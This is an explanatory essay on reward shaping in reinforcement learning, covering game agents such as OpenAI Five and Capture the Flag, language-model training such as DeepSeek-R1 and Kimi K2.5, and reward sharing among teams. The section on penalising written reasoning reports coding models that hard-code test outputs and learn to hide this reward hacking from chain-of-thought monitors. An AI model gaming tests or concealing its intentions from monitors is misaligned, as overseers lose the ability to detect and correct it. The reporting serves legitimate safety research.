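Here sₜ is the dense reward at step t, and R is the result of the match, which counts only at the final step. The coefficient αₜ fell linearly from 1 to 0 over roughly the first 10–15% of training, after which the reward depended only on the result.

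For comparison, the researchers trained other agents that received both rewards throughout. They then had the two kinds of agents play each other in 800 games at each of several points in training. The agents with the faded reward won clearly more often in both wrestling and penalties.

The losing agents had learned to collect the dense reward. The wrestlers stood up and moved to the centre of the ring, the only actions that earned it. The goalkeeper learned to stay on its feet but not to defend. The kicker carried the ball towards the goal instead of shooting, so a goalkeeper trained with the faded reward could easily stop it. The sizes of the rewards help explain this. A humanoid received 5 points for every step it stayed upright, so standing for 200 steps earned as much as winning.

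Bansal and colleagues kept some hand-made rewards. A successful goalkeeper always got an extra 500 points for touching the ball and another 500 for still standing at the end, because the researchers found this made the defending look more realistic. They also found that the agents could not learn without the dense reward at the start.

OpenAI Five kept its shaped rewards throughout training. They suited Dota much better than a bonus for standing suits wrestling, so it had less to gain from fading them out. The zero-embedding accident suggests that fading might still have helped somewhat, since a reward based only on winning would at least have reflected the difference between the two versions. But a win-only reward is also a much noisier signal, and a Dota match takes far longer than a wrestling bout.

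### Evolving the rewards

DeepMind gave AlphaStar extra rewards for following human build orders, and its Capture the Flag agents adjusted their own rewards as they trained.

By default, Quake III Arena gives a player 6 points for capturing a flag, 5 when a teammate captures one, 2 for tagging an opponent who is carrying the flag, and 1 each for picking up a flag, returning one or tagging any other opponent. It deducts no points. Jaderberg and colleagues distinguished 13 events, including bad ones such as being tagged, and gave every agent its own weight for each event. The weights started positive for good events and negative for bad ones. For each agent, the researchers drew the starting size at random from between 0.1 and 10.

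Each of 30 agents used reinforcement learning to maximise its own weighted rewards, while an evolutionary process called population-based training compared pairs of agents by their estimated chance of beating each other. The weaker agent copied the stronger one's network, reward weights and training settings. Each copied reward weight or training setting then had a 5% chance of changing by 20% up or down, and the agent had to play at least 1,000 games before it could change again. Reward weights that produced winning agents spread through the population and replaced the others.

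The weights shifted during training. Early on, the agents had a large reward for picking up the enemy flag. This reward later shrank, while the reward for tagging opponents and the penalty for letting them capture a flag both doubled. Over the same period, the agents defended their home base more often. The process produced a schedule similar to the one Bansal and colleagues set by hand, in which rewards for basic skills give way to rewards for what wins matches.

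According to DeepMind's later post, *Capture the Flag* (Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2019), the best agents reached nearly 1,600 on the Elo rating scale from chess. Self-play agents trained on the default Quake points levelled off below strong human players, and those trained only on winning stayed near 500, the random agent's rating. But evolved rewards were only one of three differences between the best agents and the self-play agents. The best agents also trained in a population, and their networks processed information at two speeds.

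In a separate test that allows a cleaner comparison, pairs of identical agents played a version of the game without opponents, where they only had to fetch flags. None of the agents had trained on this version.

| Training | Reward | Flags per match |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | Default Quake points | 9 |
| Population | Default Quake points | 14 |
| Population | Evolved | 23 |
| Population, with the two-speed network | Evolved | 37 |

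Evolving the rewards raised the score from 14 to 23 with everything else unchanged, and the new network then added even more. The Quake points are a fairly weak baseline, since the game's designers meant them as a scoreboard for people, not a training signal. A carefully designed table like OpenAI's might have come closer to the evolved rewards. The test also had no opponents to defend against, so it measured only navigation and teamwork.

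Only the evolutionary level used a single signal per match, whether the team won, though the post describes the agents as learning from that signal alone. The agents also received game points, and people had chosen the 13 events and decided which were good and which were bad. Jaderberg and colleagues note that the evolutionary process is greedy, meaning it keeps whatever wins now, even if a different reward would have led to better play later. It also takes a lot of compute because it requires a whole population of agents.

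### How good the hand-made rewards were

Berner and colleagues write that their initial choice of what to reward "worked fairly well". It was good enough for the agent to beat the world champions, but it is much harder to tell whether different weights would have done better or reached that level sooner.

The published comparisons test the shaped reward as a whole, the lane penalty, and team spirit. They don't test the individual weights, the subtraction of the enemy's reward, the time factor, the corrections for kills and last hits, or the curve for health. Between the 2018 and 2019 versions, the table's reward for denying a creep fell from 0.2 to 0.15, and the table gained entries for the Aegis and the courier.

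For a while, a bug gave heroes a large penalty for reaching level 25, but this version of the agent still beat good amateur players. On a web forum, *jsevillamol's shortform* called this a counterexample, though "hardly conclusive", to the idea that optimisation amplifies small mistakes in a goal. The bug probably did little harm. Heroes reached level 25, the highest level at the time, only in long matches, so the penalty affected few of the agent's decisions. A bug of the same size in the reward for gold would have come up every few seconds.

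In June 2018 the professional commentator Blitz judged the agent's last-hitting to be about average for a Dota player, while its choice of objectives matched a common professional strategy. The agent gave up easy gold to group together and attack towers, which OpenAI took as further evidence that it was planning for the long term and not just collecting the nearest reward. But towers carry large rewards of their own, so an agent pursuing only the shaped reward would have attacked them too. Destroying the tower with the smallest reward early in a match gives the five heroes a combined 11.25, as much as about 28 last hits.

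To separate the two explanations, OpenAI would have had to train agents with different weights and compare how often they won. Each set of weights would have needed another run on the scale of Rerun.

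## Shaped rewards for language-model agents

Language-model agents need less help to start learning than the game agents did, because a pretrained model can usually solve some of its practice problems before reinforcement learning begins. But their tasks are long, and a single grade at the end gives little information about which steps contributed to it.

Zhang (2026), in *From Reasoning to Agentic*, a survey of credit assignment, reports that a written solution to a maths problem takes from about 500 tokens to more than 30,000, while a run by an agent with tools often reaches 100,000 to 500,000. Such a run lasts 10 to 100 turns or more, each consisting of a message or tool call and the response to it.

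Developers have tried to supply the missing information by rewarding individual reasoning steps, turns, tool calls, and the format and length of the output. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, a 2026 survey, warns that each added reward gives the policy something new to exploit.

### DeepSeek-R1's simple reward

The Chinese company DeepSeek used very little shaping to train its reasoning model R1. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) gives the reward for the first version, R1-Zero, as

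reward = accuracy + format

A program checks the answer's accuracy. The model earns the format reward by writing its reasoning between a pair of markers, which separate it from the answer. For maths problems, the model must also put its final answer in a set form, such as a box, so that the program can find it.

A model's output format can drift when the reward doesn't depend on it. Singh, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?*, trained small models with a checker that accepted the last number in a solution if there was no boxed answer. The models gradually stopped boxing their answers. A checker that gave credit only for boxed answers prevented the drift without lowering accuracy.

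DeepSeek avoided learned reward models for reasoning tasks because it had found that policies exploit them in large-scale training. Early in the project it had tried process reward models, networks that score individual steps. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which reconstructs the project's decisions from DeepSeek's report, lists the reasons for dropping them. Steps in general reasoning are hard to define, and intermediate steps are hard to check for correctness. A learned reward model also "inevitably leads to reward hacking", in DeepSeek's words, and needs retraining.

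The first two problems hardly arose in Dota 2. The game engine tracks gold, health and towers, so OpenAI could reward them without anyone judging whether a move was good. A line of a proof has no such built-in measure, so a dense reward for reasoning usually depends on an estimate, which takes work to produce and may be wrong.

DeepSeek did use learned rewards later. According to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), the full R1 model first trained on reasoning tasks with rewards for accuracy, format and keeping to one language. A later stage added learned preference rewards for helpfulness and safety, which a program cannot check. R1's training thus started with the most reliable reward, and proxies were added once its reasoning was solid. Bansal and colleagues trained their wrestlers in the opposite order, starting with crude proxies and finishing with the real result.

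### What step rewards cost

Singh and colleagues tested a way to score steps without a learned judge. They cut each solution into six segments and had the model write several new endings from each of the five cuts. The share of endings that reach the correct answer estimates the chance of success from that point. Each segment's score is the change in this estimate from its start to its end. If three of four endings succeed from one cut and only one of four from the next, the segment between them scores 0.25 − 0.75 = −0.5 and probably contains a mistake.

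This is a difference in potentials, with γ = 1 and the chance of success as the potential. This potential is close to the ideal one from the shaping theorem, but it is the chance of success under the current policy rather than the best one.

The baseline was GRPO, a common method that scores each attempt as a whole against the average of its group. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model, the step rewards scored 1.5 percentage points higher than GRPO after the same number of updates. But with four endings per cut, the endings made up 91% of all the tokens the model generated. As a result, 12.25 million tokens were enough for only 50 updates with the step rewards, compared with 584 without them.

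| Endings per cut | Accuracy compared with plain GRPO, equal tokens | Accuracy compared with plain GRPO, equal training time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −6.8 points | −2.2 points |
| 2 | −11.2 points | −5.1 points |
| 4 | −14.9 points | −7.8 points |

These figures come from twelve pairs of runs, and plain GRPO did better in every pair at equal training time. In an earlier set of five pairs, the gap at equal tokens was 14.3 points. The gap is smaller at equal training time than at equal tokens because a computer can generate endings in large batches and never trains on them.

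Shaping therefore speeds up learning per update here, as it did in the games, but slows it once the resources needed to produce the reward are included. OpenAI Five did not face this trade-off because reading a hero's gold from the game takes almost no resources.

It is unclear how far the result extends to agents. The equal-token tests used models with at most 4 billion parameters, and the solutions were only a few hundred tokens long. A single final grade gives less information about a task with a hundred turns, so step credit could be more useful there. But each extra ending would also take more work to produce, because the agent would have to rerun its tools from the middle of the task.

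The same tokens may help more if used elsewhere. Singh and colleagues also tried choosing practice problems that the model was predicted to solve about half the time, since a group of attempts that all succeed or all fail provides no training signal. With the same number of tokens, this curriculum raised accuracy by 0.8 points on the same model and 1.7 points on a smaller one. These gains are modest, and doubling the initial learning rate of plain GRPO came within half a point of them.

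A separate experiment varied the weight of the step rewards. Accuracy was within three points of plain GRPO's at low weights but ended 12.4 points lower at a high weight. To check whether the step rewards had started pushing the policy in the wrong direction, Singh and colleagues compared their contribution to each update with an independent estimate of what would raise accuracy. The two matched closely throughout, with a cosine of at least 0.969, even as accuracy fell from 25% to 12%. The policy had also moved about 30 times as far from its starting point as in the low-weight runs, measured by KL divergence, which suggests that it had over-optimised the reward.

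The failure resembles the proxy problem in OpenAI Five, where the shaped reward did not show that the win rate could be improved. Here, a test of the reward's direction did not show that accuracy was collapsing. The researchers found out by measuring the win rate in the first case and accuracy in the second.

### Rewards for turns, tools and length

Shaped rewards are easier to produce for tool-using agents, because a program can sometimes check whether a search found the right page or a command ran. *Reinforcing Multi-Turn Reasoning in LLM Agents* (2025) compared rewarding agents for each turn with rewarding them only at the end, on two tasks. Per-turn rewards made training more stable and improved final performance, both with GRPO and with PPO, the algorithm used to train OpenAI Five. This is some evidence that the finding from games also applies to language-model agents when the extra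 rewards are reliable and easy to compute, but it comes from only two tasks.

*Empowering Multi-Turn Tool-Integrated Agentic Reasoning with Group Turn Policy Optimization* (2025) gives failed attempts partial credit based on how similar the agent's code is to code from successful attempts at the same problem. A nearly correct program then earns more reward than one that is far from correct. But if every attempt fails, the method has no successful code to compare with, so it adds nothing in the case where plain GRPO provides no learning signal. Code can also resemble a correct solution but still contain a critical error.

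Rewarding tool calls directly allows a simpler exploit. Zhang's *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), a survey of training for teams of models, describes agents that make many redundant calls when each successful call earns a reward, much as the boat in the lagoon repeatedly hit targets. In response, some developers reward a call only if the whole task succeeds, which brings back part of the credit assignment problem.

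Long reasoning uses a lot of compute, so its length needs a limit, but a fixed limit can teach a model to stop thinking too soon. *Kimi K2.5* (2026), the technical report on a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, found that models trained under rigid limits kept their reasoning short even when they later had room for more.

Its solution alternates between training phases with and without a length budget. In the budgeted phase, a correct answer earns its reward only if it fits the budget, which the team sets in advance for each problem from the lengths of the model's own correct answers. The budget applies only to problems the model already solves often enough. On an earlier Kimi model, the method cut output by 25–30% with a negligible effect on performance. The model wrote fewer repeated checks and mechanical calculations.

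### Potential-based shaping on text

When a model writes text without tools, its state is the prompt plus everything it has written so far. Each token makes the text longer, so the model can never return to an earlier state, unlike the agent in the example with A and B. The model can still collect a plain bonus repeatedly, for example by repeating a kind of sentence that a judge likes.

Potential-based shaping removes that incentive. If γ = 1 and every finished answer has a potential of zero, the shaping rewards over a whole answer add up to −Φ(prompt), whatever the model writes.

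In GRPO, potential-based shaping has no effect if the trainer adds up each attempt's rewards before comparing attempts. If a prompt's potential is 0.4, every attempt loses 0.4 and the group average falls by the same amount, so every advantage is unchanged. Shaping can only help if the trainer assigns credit to separate parts of the answer, as Singh and colleagues did.

*Meta-Learned Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) states the theorem for language models and adds a learned shaping term to a reward model's score. The theorem's guarantee applies only if that term is potential-based, and it is less useful here than in a game. In Dota 2 the underlying reward can be winning, but a reward model's score is already a proxy, so the theorem would also preserve any incentive to produce answers that the reward model overrates.

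### Kimi K2.5's fading bonuses

Kimi K2.5 is the closest parallel to the game projects because it learned to coordinate many agents through training bonuses that were gradually removed. One model, the orchestrator, can do a task itself or split it into parts and launch subagents to work on them at the same time. The subagents are frozen earlier versions of the model, so only the orchestrator learns. According to Kimi's announcement, the orchestrator can direct up to 100 subagents and 1,500 tool calls.

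The reward has three terms:

r = λ₁ · r_parallel + λ₂ · r_finish + r_perf

r_perf is for how well the orchestrator completes the task. r_parallel is for launching subagents, and it counters what the report calls "serial collapse", in which the orchestrator falls back on doing everything itself. Five heroes crowding into one lane in Dota 2 were stuck in much the same way. A single agent already works fairly well, and a clumsy division of labour does worse until the orchestrator has practised it.

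An agent can exploit a bonus for launching subagents by launching many of them without dividing the task usefully. The report calls this "spurious parallelism". The r_finish term is meant to prevent it by rewarding the share of assigned subtasks that subagents complete.

Suppose, for illustration, that both weights are 0.3, r_parallel is 1 whenever the orchestrator launches a large group, and r_perf is the chance of solving the task.

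| Behaviour | Chance of success | Subtasks finished | Success only | With r_parallel | With both bonuses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Works alone | 0.60 | none assigned | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Launches subagents on vague subtasks | 0.55 | 20% | 0.55 | 0.85 | 0.91 |
| Launches subagents on trivial subtasks | 0.55 | 100% | 0.55 | 0.85 | 1.15 |
| Divides the work, without practice | 0.40 | 90% | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.97 |
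| Divides the work, with practice | 0.80 | 90% | 0.80 | 1.10 | 1.37 |

With no bonuses, an inexperienced orchestrator scores highest by working alone. Adding only r_parallel makes the vague subtasks score higher than a real division of labour, and adding r_finish as well corrects that. But r_finish is also a proxy, and an orchestrator could satisfy it with subtasks too trivial to fail. In this example, the trivial subtasks score higher than a real division of labour until the orchestrator becomes good at dividing the work.

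Kimi's developers reduce λ₁ and λ₂ to zero during training so that the final policy is optimized only for the task. They call this "staged reward shaping" in their announcement. In the example, the orchestrator would go back to working alone if the bonuses faded too early, and would have more time to learn the trivial subtasks if they faded late.

Kimi also limits the number of "critical steps" instead of the total number of steps. At each stage, this measure counts the orchestrator's own steps plus those of the slowest subagent. Suppose the orchestrator takes one step to launch three subagents, which need 10, 12 and 30 steps. The total is 53 steps, but only 31 are critical. Dividing the same work into parts of 17, 17 and 18 steps lowers the critical steps to 19. Launching ten more idle subagents saves no critical steps, so the limit discourages the exploit independently of the bonuses.

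The trained swarm scored 78.4% on BrowseComp, a test of finding hard-to-locate information on the web, compared with 60.6% for a single K2.5 agent. Part of the gain comes from memory, because each subagent keeps its own working notes and returns only its results. A single agent that discarded old tool outputs when its context filled up scored 74.9%, only 3.5 points below the swarm. On WideSearch, which requires collecting many separate facts, the swarm raised the score from 72.7% to 79.0% and reached a given level of performance 3 to 4.5 times faster.

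These results compare a swarm with a single agent, so they don't show what the two bonuses contributed or whether fading them mattered. Zhang's survey of teams notes that Kimi has not published the schedule for the weights or enough detail on ablations (runs that leave out one component) for others to reproduce the method. The number of parallel subagents rose along with accuracy during training, as one would expect if dividing the work had become worthwhile. But the limit on critical steps would have the same effect, and so would the practice tasks, which Kimi designed to be too large for one agent to finish in time.

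Kimi's bonuses may have been essential, or they may have saved some training time at most, like the lane penalty in Dota 2. Zhang found no theory of when to fade such bonuses, and suggests tying the schedule to a measure of learning progress instead of the number of training steps.

### Penalties on written reasoning

The game agents produced no explanations of their play, so developers had to guess their plans from how they played. A reasoning model writes out its intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before it answers. Developers can read this text, usually with another model's help, and look for signs of cheating.

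Penalising a model when its reasoning contains a plan to cheat can discourage open cheating but leave hidden cheating with the highest reward. Suppose a coding model earns a reward of 1 for passing its tests. It passes honestly 40% of the time, but can always pass by taking a shortcut, such as writing the expected outputs into the program. If a judge deducts 0.8 whenever the reasoning mentions a shortcut, honest work earns 0.4 on average, a shortcut the model mentions earns 0.2, and a shortcut it doesn't mention earns 1.

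In a 2025 OpenAI experiment led by Bowen Baker, the first author of the hide-and-seek paper, researchers trained a reasoning model on coding tasks where it had learned to cheat. They used a second model to read its reasoning and lower the reward when it found an intention to cheat. A little of this pressure helped, but with too much, the model stopped revealing its intentions in its reasoning and kept cheating at a significant rate.

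Google later did something similar by accident. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for shortcuts also applied to the model's written reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During the run, words associated with reward hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while features of the solutions that indicate hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the model carried out without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

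If the 26% applies to the number of hacks, for every 100 at the start of training there were 126 at the end. Hacks the model didn't mention rose from about 11 to 46, while those it mentioned fell only from about 89 to 80. A monitor that counted suspicious words would have shown an improvement even though the total number of hacks increased.

A model might also stop discussing a trick because it has become routine. Google's comparison run, in which the developers hid the reasoning from the grader, counts against this explanation because the model's mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This was one small run with a model that was not part of any product, so the exact percentages may not carry over to larger models. The direction of the result matches OpenAI's, and the reward also favours it. The model already left some hacks unmentioned at the start, so training had examples to reinforce.

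Penalising a model's reasoning creates a problem that the proxy rewards in the games did not, because the penalty changes the evidence developers would use to check whether it worked. OpenAI Five's reward for gold was an imperfect guide to winning, but it could not alter the record of who had won, so the team could always check the agent against its results. Google could see the increase in hacking because it also examined the solutions, and it cites this run as an example of why it does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

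Some rewards affect a model's reasoning without giving it a reason to hide anything. DeepSeek's rewards for format and for keeping to one language make the reasoning easier to read. Kimi's length budget shortens the reasoning, but the repeated checks and mechanical calculations it removed are probably of little use to a monitor. A model has a reason to hide its behaviour when its reward depends on what its reasoning reveals about that behaviour.

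A model can hide its intentions more easily if it can control what it writes while thinking. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reported that leading models had little of this control. But Cheng points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro had very strong control, which went unnoticed at its release because the test did not yet exist.

By November, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) had found that reinforcement learning and training on model-written text can both increase this control. Better base models and some architecture changes also let models solve more problems without writing out their reasoning. Both abilities are imperfect indicators of how well monitoring works, but OpenAI expects them to make more capable models harder to monitor. Not penalizing the reasoning removes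 one direct incentive to hide things, but it may not be enough to keep the reasoning informative.

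## Team spirit and the sharing of reward

When several agents work as a team, a designer has to decide who receives each reward as well as which events to reward. In OpenAI Five, many of the shaped rewards, such as those for gold and health, went to a single hero. A parameter that OpenAI called team spirit, written τ, set how much of these rewards the other four heroes received. If ρᵢ is the reward that hero i earns and ρ̄ is the average over all five heroes, hero i trains on

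rᵢ = (1 − τ)ρᵢ + τρ̄

At τ = 0 every hero keeps what it earns, and at τ = 1 all five receive the average. Suppose one hero earns 1 and its teammates earn nothing, so the average is 0.2. At τ = 0.3, the hero keeps 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.76, and each teammate gets 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06. The five amounts still add up to 1 because sharing only moves reward between heroes.

Team rewards, such as those for towers, go in full to all five heroes, so τ does not affect them. Raising τ reduces the reward a hero gets from its own earnings, which makes team rewards count for more by comparison. The fall of the tower with the smallest reward is worth as much to a hero as collecting 375 gold when τ = 0, and 1,875 gold when τ = 1.

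### The case for sharing and its cost

Berner and colleagues regarded full sharing as the real objective, because they wanted each hero to act for the success of the whole team. With less sharing, heroes turn down sacrifices that would help the team. If a hero gives up a reward of 1 so that its teammates gain b in total, its own reward changes by

−(1 − 0.8τ) + 0.2τb

At τ = 0.3, the sacrifice is worthwhile only if the teammates together gain at least 12.7 times what the hero loses. At τ = 1, it is worthwhile whenever the team has a net gain.

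But sharing also rewards heroes for things they did not do. If a hero is wandering while a teammate across the map kills a creep, the shared reward makes the wandering more likely.

A simplified calculation shows how much noise sharing adds. Assume that the five heroes' rewards vary independently and by the same amount, and that an action affects only the reward of the hero who takes it. As τ rises, the action has a smaller effect on that hero's reward, and more of the variation comes from teammates. The number of games needed to detect the effect equally well grows by a factor of

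1 + 4(0.2τ)² / (1 − 0.8τ)²

| Team spirit | Earner keeps | Each teammate gets | Gain to teammates that justifies a loss of 1 | Games needed, compared with no sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | No gain is enough | 1 |
| 0.3 | 0.76 | 0.06 | 12.7 | 1.02 |
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 6 | 1.11 |
| 0.8 | 0.36 | 0.16 | 2.25 | 1.79 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 1 | 5 |

In this model, most of the downside comes from the last step, from 0.8 to 1. Real matches are more complicated because heroes in the same fight gain and lose together. Still, the table suggests why a designer might start with little sharing and add more later. A beginner mostly needs to learn skills that affect its own rewards, such as staying alive and hitting its target. Sacrifices for the team matter more once it has those skills. Berner and colleagues give a similar reason for starting with little sharing.

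Sharing reward also affects which hero collects the gold. A hero that leaves gold to a teammate loses a fraction 1 − τ of the gold's value, so at τ = 1 it loses nothing and can leave the gold to whichever hero will use it best. During training, OpenAI Five began to concentrate its resources in its strongest heroes, as human teams do. The rise in team spirit may have contributed, but much else about the agent changed over the same period.

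### Schedules and tests

OpenAI raised team spirit (τ) from 0.3 to 1.0 while training OpenAI Five. OpenAI's June 2018 progress report, on an earlier version, says τ rose from 0 to 1. Rerun, the second agent, also started at 0.3. About 13 days in, when its skill rating was around 210, the team began raising τ to 0.8 over a day or two. The team planned to raise it to 1.0 later, but Rerun reached OpenAI Five's level before then.

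Rerun overtook OpenAI Five without ever training with full reward sharing, so full sharing was not needed to reach that level. This doesn't show that a team spirit of 0.8 is better than 1.0, because Rerun also avoided ten months of changes to the game and the network.

Berner and colleagues directly tested team spirit only in early training. They compared different values in runs that lasted about a week, with batches one-eighth the size of Rerun's. The agent with no reward sharing learned fastest up to a rating of about 125, a little above the hand-written bot's 105. The runs with team spirit at 0.3 and 0.5 soon overtook it, and the 0.5 run reached 150 and 175 fastest. They hypothesised that 1.0 would be best late in training because it matches the real objective, but did not test this.

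OpenAI also tried choosing τ at random for each game, hoping that a mixture of selfish and selfless games would lead the agent to explore different styles of play. This experiment left 128 unneeded numbers in the network. The team soon decided that the randomisation wasn't helping and dropped it, but the trial was too short to rule out a later benefit.

### The Divine Rapier

The effect of a new item may have depended on how much the heroes were sharing reward when OpenAI introduced it. The Divine Rapier is a valuable item that drops when its owner dies, and any ally or enemy can then pick it up. When OpenAI tried to reproduce its results with every item available from the start, the agents' reward and skill rating fell as they began to use the Rapier. When OpenAI repeated the experiment without the Rapier, the rating kept rising.

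OpenAI Five did not have this problem. Its developers added the Rapier on 28 November 2018, five months into training, when τ had already reached 1. Berner and colleagues suspect this order mattered. A single death can transfer so much value that rewards become less predictable, and the agent may fail to learn a reliable value function.

Full sharing (τ = 1) would remove part of this variation. If an ally picks up the Rapier, one hero's prospects improve and another's get worse, but both receive the same average reward. Sharing does not reduce the variation when an enemy takes the Rapier.

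The explanation remains a hypothesis, because OpenAI Five was also a much stronger player by November, and that might be why it coped with the Rapier. To separate the two causes, OpenAI would have had to introduce the item to equally skilled agents with different values of τ. If the order helped, it did so by accident, because the team added items as its engineers got around to supporting them.

### Full sharing in hide-and-seek

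The hide-and-seek agents shared their reward fully from the start. Every hider received 1 when all the hiders were out of sight and −1 when a seeker could see any of them. This is stricter than averaging the hiders' individual results. If a seeker sees one of three hiders, the average is (1 + 1 − 1) / 3 = 0.33, but the team reward is −1.

Baker and colleagues found that the hiders learned to divide their work. When building a shelter, each hider often brought a separate box. The hiders also learned to lock boxes in place before the seekers could move. Teams of two locked 25% more boxes than a single hider, and teams of three locked 36% more.

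Teams of two and three hiders locked more boxes in total than a lone hider, but well short of two and three times as many. Each member of a two-hider team locked about 63% as many boxes as a lone hider, and each member of a three-hider team about 45%. One reason may be that the teams ran out of boxes, since each game had only three to nine. The comparison varied team size and not the reward, so it doesn't show that sharing the reward caused the division of labour.

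Full sharing was probably easier to learn from here than in Dota 2, because a hider had at most two teammates and episodes were far shorter. During training, the value network also received information about the whole playing area, including what the agents could not see, so it could account for teammates' positions when predicting the reward. This removes some of the noise that teammates cause.

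### Estimating each agent's contribution

*A Comprehensive Review of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Video Games* (2025) describes team spirit as a way of managing credit assignment among the five heroes. But the formula splits every solo reward in the same proportions, regardless of which heroes helped earn it. Suppose one hero holds off the enemy while a second collects gold and a third stands idle. At τ = 0, the defender gets nothing for the gold, while at τ = 1, the idle hero gets as much as each of the other two.

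Counterfactual credit is a method that tries to measure what each agent contributed. It compares the team's expected return with what the team could have expected if one agent had acted differently:

Aᵢ = Q(s, a) − Σ_b πᵢ(b | s) Q(s, a₋ᵢ, b)

Here Q is the team's expected return, a is the set of actions the agents took, and a₋ᵢ is the same set without agent i's action. The sum averages Q over every action b that agent i might have taken, weighted by how likely the agent was to take each one. If the team's expected return is 10, and this average is 4 for the defender and 10 for the idle hero, the defender's credit is 6 and the idle hero's is 0.

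The average does not depend on the action the agent took, so it can serve as a baseline. But it is hard to learn a Q that is accurate for combinations of actions the team never tried.

Value decomposition splits up the team's value instead. In its simplest form, each agent learns its own value function, and training fits their sum to the team's return:

Q(s, a) ≈ Q₁(s, a₁) + Q₂(s, a₂) + …

Each agent can then pick the action with the highest value in its own function, and together these choices maximise the sum. This works badly when the value of one agent's action depends on what another does. In Devlin and Kudenko's matching game, two agents each pick *a* or *b*, and the reward is 10 if their picks match and −10 if they differ. The values for the two matching outcomes add up to Q₁(a) + Q₂(a) + Q₁(b) + Q₂(b) = 20. The two mismatched outcomes contain the same four terms but must add up to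 −20, so no set of values fits.

Both methods keep the team's return as the goal and estimate each agent's contribution to it. A team spirit below 1 changes the goal, but it makes the calculation much simpler.

### How much sharing makes cooperation rational

Incomplete sharing does not always change what agents should do. In the prisoner's dilemma, suppose two players get 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. With team spirit τ, a player facing a cooperator gets 3 for cooperating and

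5(1 − τ) + 2.5τ = 5 − 2.5τ

for defecting. Cooperation catches up at τ = 0.8. Against a defector, cooperating gives 2.5τ and defecting gives 1, so cooperation is already better above τ = 0.4.

| Player's choice / other's choice | τ = 0 | τ = 0.5 | τ = 0.8 | τ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate / cooperate | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Defect / cooperate | 5 | 3.75 | 3 | 2.5 |
| Cooperate / defect | 0 | 1.25 | 2 | 2.5 |
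| Defect / defect | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Cooperation therefore becomes dominant at τ = 0.8, meaning a player cannot do better by defecting, whatever the other does. Between 0.4 and 0.8, each player's best choice is the opposite of the other's.

In *Selfishness Level of Strategic Games* (Apt and Schäfer, 2011), the selfishness level α measures how much players must care about the group. It is the smallest multiple of the group's total payoff that, when added to each player's own payoff, makes the best outcome for the group a Nash equilibrium. In the example, a player who abandons mutual cooperation gains 2 and lowers the total from 6 to 5, so α = 2 / 1 = 2. For n players, this converts to team spirit as

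τ = αn / (1 + αn) = 4 / 5

The team spirit formula is older than OpenAI Five. Apt and Schäfer trace it to a model of altruism that Chen and Kempe published in 2008.

*Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer* (Willis, Du and colleagues, 2023) uses a stricter standard, which is that cooperation must be dominant. The two standards agree in the example but not in the stag hunt, where cooperating is best only if the other player also cooperates. Mutual cooperation is already an equilibrium, so the selfishness level is zero, but making cooperation dominant takes a team spirit of 2/3 in the version that Willis and colleagues analyse. The stricter standard is more useful for learning agents, which can settle into a bad equilibrium even when a good one exists.

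The amount of sharing needed also depends on team size. In another of their games, defecting earns a player 1, and cooperating gives the other players 3 in total, divided equally. Cooperation becomes dominant at τ = 0.5 with two players and 0.6 with three, and the same calculation gives about 0.71 with five. If each player's cooperation benefits only one other, targeted sharing lets each of three players keep 75% of its own reward instead of 60%.

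Such thresholds also appear when agents have to learn. In *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, Willis, Du and colleagues (2025) first trained seven agents only on their own individual rewards, then gradually increased how much reward they shared. In one game, agents harvest apples, which stop growing back in a patch if the agents strip it bare. The group's total reward jumped from 295 to 540 when the equivalent of team spirit rose from about 0.78 to 0.82. In a second game, where apples grow only if somebody cleans a river, the threshold lay between about 0.82 and 0.88. One agent cleaned full-time, picked no apples, and received its reward from its share of the others' harvest.

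In a third game, sharing slightly reduced the group's reward. The researchers found that selfish agents could do well in this game by eating the mushrooms that benefited everyone, so it was not a real social dilemma. Because there was no conflict to resolve, sharing probably just made learning harder.

In both games where sharing helped, agents trained at the threshold did better than agents with full sharing. Radke, Larson and Brecht (2022), in *The Importance of Credo in Multiagent Learning*, got a similar result with six agents in a version of the river game. At a team spirit of 0.8, where each agent's reward was 20% its own and 80% the group average, agents earned 33% more than they did with full sharing. With full sharing, four agents typically cleaned and two picked apples. The cleaners already received so much from the pickers that they had little reason to learn to pick. With slightly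 more self-interest, two agents cleaned and four picked.

Full sharing rewarded agents for exactly what the researchers wanted, but the agents earned less of it. Both groups of researchers suspect the cause was credit assignment, the problem of working out which agent's actions earned a shared reward. Their results cast some doubt on OpenAI's hypothesis that full sharing would be best late in training, although OpenAI Five had far more experience to average out the noise in the shared reward.

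### Behaviour towards outsiders

After watching OpenAI Five in 2018, the commentator Blitz said it felt like "five selfless players that know a good general strategy". The heroes were selfless only towards one another, because OpenAI subtracted the opponents' average reward from each hero's. At τ = 1, a hero gained as much when an enemy lost 1 unit of reward as when a teammate earned 1.

Sharing reward within a team gives agents no reason to help outsiders, even when the teams are not in direct competition. Radke and colleagues tested this with 25 agents in five teams. The agents played a prisoner's dilemma in pairs and could see which team their partner belonged to. An agent that cooperated gave up 1, 2 or 3 units of reward, and its partner gained 5. When teammates share all their reward, helping a teammate raises the team's total, but helping an outsider lowers it.

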